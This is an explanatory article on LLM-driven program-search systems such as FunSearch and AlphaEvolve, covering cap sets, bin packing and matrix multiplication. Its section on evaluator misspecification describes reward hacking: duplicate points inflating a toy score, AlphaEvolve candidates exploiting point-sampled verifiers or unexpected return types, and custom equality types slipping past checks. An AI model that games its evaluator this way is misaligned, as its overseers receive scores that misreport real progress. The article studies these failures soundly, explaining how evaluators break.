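# Evaluator-driven discovery systems: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

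## What an evaluator-driven discovery system is

An evaluator-driven discovery system searches for better algorithms or mathematical objects by pairing a large language model, which writes programs, with ordinary code that runs and scores each program. The best programs go into the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) introduced FunSearch, which produced new results in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor, which was applied to matrix multiplication, more than fifty open mathematical problems and Google's own data centers. Open-source versions such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed. AlphaEvolve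 is now a documented Google Cloud tool, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* labels FunSearch "legacy".

### One turn of the loop

The *proposer* is the language model, or mix of models, that writes new programs, called *candidate programs*, from earlier ones. The *evaluator* is code that someone, usually the user, wrote before the search began. It runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, and the search has no legitimate way to change it. The system stores scored candidates in the *program database* and uses them to build later prompts.

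In each cycle, the system samples a few programs from the database, favouring those with high scores. It puts them into a prompt, often with their scores and a description of the problem. The proposer returns a new program or an edit to an old one. The system runs the result under time and memory limits, and the evaluator scores the output. The system discards programs that crash, exceed a limit or return something invalid, adds the rest to the database with their scores, and samples again. Novikov and colleagues give six-line pseudocode for this cycle.

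The system must sometimes sample mediocre programs. If it always picked the best program so far, every candidate would soon be a small variation on one idea, so both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve maintain several partly separate populations.

Once the user has written the evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial, the loop can run without human input. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, describes runs that last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. That is too much to read, so in practice users look at the score and the few highest-scoring programs.

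### A toy problem

A simple example, far too small to need a language model, uses the nine points (x, y) where x and y are each 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic is modulo 3, so 0 comes after 2 and lines wrap around the edges of the grid. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their x-coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their y-coordinates do too. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. Mathematicians call such a set a cap set, and the same question in higher dimensions is a well-known open problem.

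An evaluator for the toy problem takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import combinations

GRID = {(x, y) for x in range(3) for y in range(3)}

def on_a_line(a, b, c):
    return (a[0]+b[0]+c[0]) % 3 == 0 and (a[1]+b[1]+c[1]) % 3 == 0

def evaluate(points):
    chosen = set(points)          # a repeated point counts once
    if not chosen <= GRID:
        return None               # something lies off the grid
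    for a, b, c in combinations(chosen, 3):
        if on_a_line(a, b, c):
            return None
    return len(chosen)
```

Suppose a candidate program returns (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The four triples of these points have coordinate sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) modulo 3. None of these is (0,0), so no triple is a line and the score is 4.

No valid set has more than 4 points. Suppose there were five points with no three on a line. Each row of the grid is a line and holds at most two of them, so the rows must hold two, two and one. Call the point that is alone in its row P. The three other lines through P cover every grid point outside P's row, so the remaining four points all lie on those three lines. Two of the four must therefore share one of these lines with P, which puts three points on a line.

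The evaluator does not contain that argument. It can confirm that a set of four is valid, but it cannot show that a set of five is impossible.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

The small grid has only 512 possible sets of points, and a computer can try them all. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3 to the power 1600. An ordinary computer can still check a proposed set of 500 points in seconds, although it contains about 20.7 million triples.

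Many problems have solutions that are much quicker to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving the hardest problems in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists.

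Some solutions are harder to test than to propose. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Novikov and colleagues accordingly leave tasks that need manual experiments out of AlphaEvolve's scope. In mathematics, as Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, one example is enough to show that a solution exists, but showing that none exists usually takes much more. The toy evaluator has this limit, and so does AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding good constructions rather than for proving bounds that hold for every possible construction.

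An evaluator-driven system can tolerate an unreliable proposer because checking each proposal takes little computation. Language models often produce code that is plausible but wrong. This is a serious defect in most settings, but here a wrong program only uses up one run of the evaluator. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 100,000 improves on the best known result and the system makes a million proposals, roughly as many as FunSearch used. On average it would find ten improvements, and if the proposals are independent, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

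The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the evaluator. If one proposal in 100,000 earns a high score for a bad reason, a million proposals will include about ten of those, and nothing in the loop separates them from the real improvements. The problem may be worse than that, because proposals are not independent, since each builds on earlier high scorers. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can come to dominate the choice of parents. Its trick then spreads through the population, and the rest of the search is worth very little.

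Besides being quick to compute, the score needs to reflect partial progress. If candidates can only pass or fail, the search cannot favor a near miss over nonsense. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard theorem proving as a poor fit for FunSearch because it is unclear how to give a half-finished proof a useful score. Satisfying as many logical clauses as possible is a much better fit, since the count of satisfied clauses shows whether a change helped.

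### Exact and approximate evaluators

An exact evaluator fully determines whether an object has the stated property. The function `evaluate` above is exact because it uses whole numbers and checks every triple. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues made their evaluator exact by rounding the numbers in each proposed algorithm to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that a small numerical error cannot make an incorrect result look correct.

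An approximate evaluator samples, simulates or estimates the property its author wants. Sometimes this is unavoidable because the property involves infinitely many cases. Suppose the task is to find a function that never goes below zero between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all 101 points, but it is negative on half the interval and drops to −1 midway between neighbouring points. Georgiev and colleagues saw this type of failure with AlphaEvolve, which exploited verifiers that checked conditions such as positivity only at discrete points.

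Whether an evaluator is exact can depend on the claim its score is used to support. FunSearch's bin-packing evaluator counts how many bins a packing rule uses on a set of sample problems. The count is exact for those problems, but it is only an estimate of how the rule will do on new ones, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the new problems resemble the sample.

### When the score and the goal come apart

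Now suppose that the author of the toy evaluator had written it slightly differently:

```python
def evaluate_loose(points):
    for a, b, c in combinations(points, 3):
        if a != b and a != c and b != c and on_a_line(a, b, c):
            return None
    return len(points)
```

Testing only distinct points looks reasonable, because three copies of one point always add up to a multiple of 3 in each coordinate, and `on_a_line` would wrongly report a line. But the function no longer turns the list into a set, and it returns the length of the list, so duplicates count toward the score. If a candidate program returns the point (0,0) a hundred times, none of the 161,700 triples consists of three different points. The line test never runs, and the program scores 100 on a grid that has nine points.

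A score of 100 would make anyone suspicious. A partial fix can give a wrong score that is harder to notice. Deleting the three inequality tests makes a hundred copies of (0,0) fail, as they should, but a list that contains each of the four good points twice still passes, because two copies of one point and one copy of another never add up to zero. That list scores 8, which someone who did not know that the maximum is 4 might well believe.

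*Evaluator misspecification* is a difference between what the evaluator scores and what its author wanted it to score. The loose evaluator's author wanted to count different points but wrote code that returns the length of a list, including any repeats. *Reward hacking* is raising the score through such a difference without progress on the intended goal. Misspecification does no harm in a run if no candidate exploits it. Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat. The proposer might produce a list with repeats by mistake, and selection would then favor that list for its higher score.

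The general idea is older than these systems and has a formal version in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if, for some behaviours A and B, one function ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. The toy evaluators fit this definition. If A is the program that returns the four good points and B is the program that returns (0,0) a hundred times, the strict evaluator scores A at 4 and B at 1, while the loose one scores A at 4 and B at 100.

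Their main theorem shows that if every possible behaviour is allowed, including randomised ones, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only when one of them gives everything the same score. For a finite set of behaviours, useful pairs that are not hackable always exist. The theorem applies only loosely to program search. It also shows that a bad pair exists, but not that a given search will find it.

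Real candidates do exploit such flaws. In a case similar to the toy example, the evaluator in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) never checked the length of the array that a candidate returned. Bäuerle and colleagues report AlphaEvolve candidates that got undeserved high scores by returning a value of an unexpected type. Even the strict grid evaluator is vulnerable. Python lets a program define its own type of object and decide when two such objects count as equal, so a candidate could still get duplicates into `set(points)`. Skalse and colleagues mention a distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with the process that produces it, but call it somewhat imprecise. The custom object illustrates why, because it changes what "equal" means inside the evaluator without any edit to the evaluator's code.

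### Ancestry, and the question of trust

The loop descends from genetic programming, which John Koza developed in the early 1990s, though earlier researchers had anticipated it. Genetic programming maintains a population of programs, alters and recombines them, and uses a scoring function to select which ones survive. Its alterations were mostly random, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that people had to tune them by hand. A language model is trained on a great deal of human code, so its changes tend to be ones a programmer might try.

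Another precedent is AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that used deep reinforcement learning to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, a problem where a computer can verify each answer exactly. AlphaTensor was specialized for this problem, which AlphaEvolve later tackled with a general-purpose method.

Evaluator-driven discovery systems share the problem of reward hacking with their evolutionary predecessors. In a 2002 experiment that Skalse and colleagues recall, a fairly weak search evolved a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator.

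Modern evaluator-driven systems are attractive because users don't have to trust the language model. Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid "any incorrect suggestions" from the underlying model, but it can only filter out the suggestions that the evaluator marks as incorrect. Georgiev and colleagues used the same system and still met what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploits gaps in the evaluator. Users therefore have to trust the evaluator, a short piece of code that a person wrote in advance, usually without knowing what kinds of programs it would have to judge. A stronger language model will find more real improvements and presumably more of these gaps, in programs that the user may be unable to follow. It is unclear whether users can rely on the evaluator when the search is stronger than they are.

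## FunSearch: cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. It ran the same loop on its two main applications, with an exact evaluator for cap sets and, in effect, an approximate one for bin packing. The cap set results remain true, though mathematicians have since improved on one. The packing rules did well on the kind of workload they evolved on, but some did very badly on others.

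### One function inside a fixed program

The user gives FunSearch an evaluator and a program skeleton in which only one function can change. (AlphaEvolve later dropped this restriction.) A cap set in n dimensions is a set of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, that obeys the rule of the toy grid: no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3 in every coordinate. The skeleton for this problem is a greedy algorithm, which adds one vector at a time and never removes any. In simplified form it looks like this:

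```python
def solve(n):
    vectors = all_vectors(n)          # in dictionary order
    vectors.sort(key=lambda v: priority(v, n), reverse=True)
    chosen = []
    for v in vectors:
        if can_be_added(v, chosen):   # completes no line
            chosen.append(v)
    return chosen

def priority(v, n):                   # the only part that evolves
    return 0.0
```

The `priority` function gives each vector a number, and the loop tries the vectors from highest to lowest. Even a nonsensical priority function produces a valid cap set, just a small one. The starting function above gives every vector the same priority, so the loop tries them in dictionary order and keeps exactly those made of 0s and 1s. It rejects any vector containing a 2 because that vector completes a line with two earlier vectors, the copies of it with all 2s changed to 0s and with all 2s changed to 1s. In eight dimensions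 this leaves 2^8 = 256 vectors, the size the search has to improve on.

To build a prompt, FunSearch samples two earlier priority functions, renames the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`, and adds the header of an empty `priority_v2` for the language model to complete. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that more added little. They used Codey, a Google code model from the PaLM 2 family, with no extra training on the problems. They chose a fast model over a better but slower one because each result took about a million samples.

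FunSearch's separate populations are called islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the new function to that island. To replace islands that have got stuck, FunSearch ranks them all by their best program every four hours and empties the worse half. It then restarts each empty island with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that earn identical scores on every test input, so that a hundred variants of one idea do not crowd out the rest. It picks group i, with score s_i, with probability

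p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. If T were 8, a group 16 points ahead of another would be e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen. T falls steadily as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on the best groups. Inside a group, FunSearch favors shorter programs.

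The skeleton calls the priority function for each of the 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions, so a slow function can fail just by exceeding the time limit. Scoring a program can take minutes on some problems, so the team typically ran 15 copies of the model alongside 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. They estimated that a run of two million samples would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud.

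### A cap set of 512 points

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8, FunSearch found a larger cap set than any previously known.

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known before | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

The earlier record of 496 relied on a complex way of combining cap sets from lower dimensions, which the researchers did not give FunSearch. The winning priority function depends partly on whether a vector has the same entry at mirrored positions, such as the second and last. After reading the code, the researchers rewrote the set by hand as four groups of 128 vectors, each with its own rule about which entries are zero and which mirrored entries match. Some of the set's properties closely resemble those of the Hill cap, the largest possible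 cap set in six dimensions.

The evaluator checks that the output is a cap set and returns its size. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector completes a line, so a checker can go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that each pair's third vector is absent, without trying every triple. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that cap sets are finite, so a computer can always decide whether a given set is one.

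Anyone can verify the result without trusting Codey or the evolved program by writing a checker from the definition of a cap set and running it on the list of 512 vectors. As in the toy problem, this check doesn't show whether a larger set exists.

Finding the set was much harder than checking it. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, so at that rate a team that stopped after ten runs would have missed it about three times in four. *QUBE* (2024), which presents a later system of the same kind, suggests how much luck and set-up matter. It re-ran FunSearch with a different model and different hardware, and the re-run's best set in dimension 8 was 16 points smaller than QUBE's own, the same as the gap between 496 and 512.

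### The growth rate of cap sets

The other cap set result concerns how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases. Joining every vector of one cap set end to end with every vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, and its size is the product of the two sizes. The size of the largest cap set therefore grows at least exponentially with the dimension. The growth factor per dimension, called the capacity, is the smallest number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds, where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions.

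Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, but the record 512-point set in dimension 8 gives a weaker bound (512^(1/8), about 2.181) than the older 112-point set in dimension 6 (about 2.196). The best bounds at the time came from *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets more efficiently than by plain joining.

An admissible set consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly w nonzero entries, and no two have the same set of nonzero positions. Any three of the vectors must have a coordinate where their values are 0, 1 and 2, two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. The set is full if it has one vector for every possible choice of w positions, which is 792 vectors for n = 12 and w = 7.

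In 2022 Fred Tyrrell raised the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2180 using a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints. FunSearch found a full (12, 7) set, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the function that produced this set handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any one group left the whole set unchanged.

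They guessed that larger sets with this symmetry would exist and searched only for those, which made the search space much smaller. FunSearch found a full (15, 10) set of 3,003 vectors, which gives a lower bound of 2.2194. It then found a partial (24, 17) set with 237,984 of the 346,104 possible vectors, which raises the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. The small increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 compounds with dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions, 2.2202^1000 is roughly 2.7 times 2.2180^1000. The best upper bound is still much higher, at about 2.756.

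These bounds rest on a finite check of the admissible set, which a computer can do, and on an older theorem by Yves Edel that turns such a set into large cap sets. Neither the check nor the theorem depends on the language model.

Reading the code revealed the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of full (12, 7) admissible sets have it, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the preference for short programs, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise credits FunSearch's success to evolving programs, which capture structure that a raw list of points would not.

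FunSearch no longer holds the record for the capacity bound. *X-evolve* (2025) raised it slightly, to 2.2203. According to Lu (2026) in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Eric Naslund then announced 2.22175 in September 2026. Lu claims 2.2292, a gain about four times the size of FunSearch's, and provides an exact integer certificate that others can re-run.

Lu's new construction still uses the 512-point set. Lu deletes one coordinate from each of its vectors and builds on the 160 points where two of the shortened vectors coincide. In higher dimensions, hand-made constructions remain important. *The Endless Exam* (2026) lists published records of 2,432 points in dimension 10 and 5,504 in dimension 11, against proven upper bounds of 5,619 and 16,857. The product of the 512-point set and the four-point set in two dimensions has only 2,048 points in dimension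 10.

### Which parts mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time and ran each version five times on the symmetric (15, 10) problem.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
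| No skeleton: the model writes the whole ordering | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random code changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to tell two successes from one, or even from none, with much confidence. The average size of the sets is more informative, and by that measure the skeleton and the evolution of prompts mattered most. StarCoder never found the full set, but its partial sets beat the previous bound on the capacity.

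The runs that used random changes instead of the language model are the best test of whether the model was necessary. After more than 50 million programs, every such run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003. The team also had to keep adding operations by hand, even though they already knew what good solutions looked like. Still, random changes did better than the team had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection process account for a good part of the result.

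They also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, the solver reached only (9, 5), the smallest of five cases. With Tyrrell's hand-made constraints, it reached (11, 7). FunSearch reached (12, 7) without hints and (15, 10) with the symmetry. The team did not try the solver with that symmetry, so the (15, 10) result does not separate the benefit of searching through programs from the benefit of a smaller search space.

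FunSearch found it much easier to search for admissible sets than to search directly for cap sets in dimension 8. All 15 of its runs on admissible sets, across three sizes, improved on the earlier capacity bound.

### Bin packing: scoring a sample

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each item into a bin before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The *first fit* rule puts the item into the first bin with room for it. *Best fit* chooses the bin that will have the least space left. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives every available bin a score. The skeleton then puts the item into the bin with the highest score.

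The evaluator packs several lists of items with the candidate rule, confirms that each packing is valid and counts the bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report the excess, which is the percentage by which this count is above a lower bound on the number of bins needed even when all the items are known in advance. A rule that uses 104 bins when the bound is 100 has 4% excess.

They used two families of workloads. The first imitates OR1, the first of four datasets in OR-Library, a standard benchmark collection. The second draws item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. The evolved rules had far fewer excess bins than first fit and best fit in nearly every case:

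| Workload | Excess bins, first fit | Excess bins, best fit | Excess bins, FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

To check whether the rules generalized, the team tested them on *held-out data* (cases not used in the search), including lists much longer than those used for evolution. They also excluded Weibull rules that explicitly used the number of bins, because such rules might work at only one scale. FunSearch beat both baselines in all ten separate runs on the Weibull problem. But the item sizes in the held-out lists came from the same distributions as those in the training lists, so the test could not show how the rules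 would perform on a different mix of items.

A set of 512 vectors with no line is permanently a cap set, while an excess of 0.32% in bin packing holds only for lists like the ones tested. *X-evolve* draws the same distinction, seeking a rule that generalizes well for bin packing but only the best solution it can find for cap sets.

### The evolved rules on other workloads

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problem instances from 12 datasets. Best fit ranked first overall. The FunSearch rule that produced the OR figures in the table came second and performed close to best fit on most datasets.

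The rule that FunSearch had evolved on Weibull workloads came last on every dataset, including one that also had Weibull item sizes but with different parameters. On average it used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% for best fit. But when Sim and colleagues ran it on the kind of Weibull lists it had evolved on, they got almost the same excellent figures as the original paper.

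Adjusting the numbers in the rules did not solve the problem. With an automatic tuner, the average excess ranged from 2.5% worse to 0.88% better. Sim and colleagues conclude that the rules are too specialized for any amount of tuning to help.

The rules do use fewer bins on the workloads in the evaluator, so their scores are legitimate. Whether the evaluator was misspecified depends on what its author wanted. It is the wrong evaluator for finding a general replacement for best fit, but a company that scores rules on its own past jobs, as Google later did for its data centers, may want rules specialized to those workloads.

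Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, explain that the evolved rule's gains on the OR-style workloads came from exploiting their lack of small items. Bins hold 150 units and item sizes run from 20 to 100. Suppose a bin has 80 units free and an item of size 65 arrives. Best fit might put it there, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. The evolved rule accepts a gap of 7 or less, and otherwise looks for a bin that would keep more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary.

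This strategy helps only when many more items are coming, because the rule leaves bins open to fill them well later. With fewer than 90 items, best fit did better on average. The evaluator did not penalize this weakness, since every training list had at least 120 items.

Herrmann and Pallez also dispute the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be easy to interpret. They could work out the OR rule from its code, although several of its eleven branches never affected a decision. The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts the score of the preceding bin in the list from each bin's score, and they had to run repeated experiments to learn what this does. In practice, the rule takes a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise mostly avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a threshold that does not appear in the code. For admissible sets, by contrast, reading the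 program led directly to a better search.

They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It puts an item into the fullest suitable bin if the gap left would be at most a. Otherwise, it uses a bin that would still have at least b units free, and if there is none it opens a new bin. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's on the OR-style workload. With a = 1 and b = 21, it did 0.12% better on the Weibull workload. Finding good values for a and b took minutes on a laptop.

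The comparison somewhat favors the simple rule, because Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each workload and, as they acknowledge, it helped to know beforehand that something better than best fit existed. Their rule also does badly on short lists. Still, the comparison weakens the idea that the packing problem was hard. They found no earlier research on online packing rules that exploit these particular distributions. FunSearch had therefore beaten two general-purpose rules on a problem for which, as far as they could tell, nobody had tried to design a specialized one.

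Later systems have improved on FunSearch's packing scores. *QUBE* reports between 11% and 42% fewer excess bins on the OR datasets than FunSearch's published results. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) evaluated candidate rules on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items, as FunSearch did, and produced a rule that matched or beat FunSearch's on most of the Weibull tests it reports. That rule did not come first on any of the 12 datasets in the wider benchmark by Sim and colleagues.

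## AlphaEvolve and the multiplication of 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in a white paper dated 16 May 2025, can change entire files of code, whereas FunSearch could change only one short function. AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer calls to a language model. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve's method is correct, which a computer can confirm in a fraction of a second. It was probably not the first of its kind, though, and it required complex numbers until other researchers reworked it.

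### From one function to whole files

The user supplies an evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues describe as a function h. In practice it is usually a Python function called `evaluate` that returns a dictionary of named scores. AlphaEvolve maximizes these scores, so the evaluator returns the negative of any quantity that should be small, such as a count of multiplications.

The user also supplies starting code and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects those parts to the evaluator. The starting code has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

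Besides earlier programs and their scores, a prompt can include instructions, equations or whole research papers. The language model can write additional instructions for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. The model usually answers with search-and-replace edits, copying an exact piece of the current program and then giving the text that should replace it. In the white paper's example, one proposal doubles an image classifier's three blocks of layers and switches to a different training method. The model can also rewrite very short programs in full.

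AlphaEvolve uses the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce most of the proposals and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute an occasional better one. Its program database combines islands, as in FunSearch, with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by some feature, such as length or running time, and keeps the best program in each cell. An unusual program can then survive even if its score is mediocre overall.

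The white paper compares the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines or accelerators |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, with better results from better models |
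| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples, it can use much slower evaluators. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate each new program. At that rate, 5,000 programs would take half a million compute-hours, so it is important to reject bad programs early. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an *evaluation cascade*, which tests each candidate on small or easy problems first and moves it on to harder ones only if it does well enough. The cascade can reject a program that is weak on the easy tests but would have done well on the hard ones.

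Users can have AlphaEvolve optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the result even when they cared about only one score. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas.

One of the scores can come from a language model instead of code. The white paper's example is simplicity, which is hard to express as a formula. A separate model call grades the program, and AlphaEvolve either adds the grade to the dictionary or discards programs that fail. This makes part of the evaluator approximate, even when the rest is exact, and it means the text of a candidate program, including its comments, can affect its grade. The white paper doesn't discuss whether the search could end up exploiting this. The matrix problem doesn't need such a grade, because its goal can be written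 in a few lines of code.

### Which parts of the loop produce the gains

Novikov and colleagues removed components of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran each reduced version on the search for matrix multiplication methods. In one version the language model always saw the same starting program, so nothing evolved. Others left out the background material, left out the evolving instructions, allowed changes to only one function, or used a single small model. They also ran the first two versions on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Each removal made the results significantly worse.

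The version without evolution amounts to repeated sampling, and the full system beat it on both problems with the same computing budget. The white paper reports these results as curves averaged over all the target problems, with three runs per setting. The curves show that evolution helped on average, but not whether repeated sampling would have found the 48-multiplication method.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders have mostly studied similar open systems. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four such systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. They tested how much of the progress came from new ideas and how much from better numbers in existing programs.

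For this test they took programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to pick out the adjustable constants. They tuned those constants with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Each program got only 24 evaluations. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs they could compare with the best program of the whole run, 13 equalled or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on a geometry problem finished with a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the same run reached 0.886.

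This result fits the bin-packing study by Herrmann and Pallez, where a simple rule with two tuned numbers beat FunSearch's rules. On the mathematical problems, the later rounds of a run seem to be a compute-heavy way of adjusting constants, though the early rounds still have to produce a program worth tuning.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases in which a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score. The prompt, which includes earlier programs, evidently matters more than any single lucky answer, though a good part of the score still depends on chance.

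Much of the search was wasted. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier from an ancestor of the same program. On the mathematical problems, the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds did not contribute to it. The most common kind of edit adjusted constants, but edits that restructured the program or made it faster were more likely to raise the score. Importing an outside library had the highest success rate, but that figure is less reliable because a language model sorted the edits into types, and this was the only type on which its labels did not agree well with human ones.

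Pelleriti and colleagues also re-scored 30 programming-contest runs on the contest's private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, give more credit to the evolutionary machinery. Their open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine mathematical problem instances, and set new records on two of them. When they removed parts of the system, they found that its best results depended on several components working together. They also report that with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, the system beat AlphaEvolve's score on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth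 of the cost of using a mix of frontier models. AlphaEvolve remained well ahead on the two autocorrelation inequality problems. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published figures, so it does not hold the computing budget equal.

The advantage of evolution over simpler search depends on the problem. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems, and describe evolution's advantage over independent sampling as very sensitive to task setup. However, their runs were much shorter than AlphaEvolve's and did not include matrix multiplication. The white paper's example of an evolved program for that problem took 15 successive edits, which changed the training method, starting values and loss function as well as the constants. Tuning the original program's constants could not have made most of those changes.

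### Fewer multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, one combines each row of A with each column of B. For 2×2 matrices, the top right entry of the product is a11·b12 + a12·b22, where a12 is the entry of A in row 1 and column 2. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the school method uses eight. Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough:

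```
m1 = a11 (b12 - b22)          m5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a11 + a12) b22          m6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m3 = (a21 + a22) b11          m7 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m4 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m5 + m4 - m2 + m6       c12 = m1 + m2
c21 = m3 + m6                 c22 = m5 + m7 + m1 - m3
```

For example, c12 is the sum of m1 and m2. The product m1 expands to a11·b12 − a11·b22, and m2 expands to a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two a11·b22 terms cancel in the sum, which leaves a11·b12 + a12·b22, the correct value of c12.

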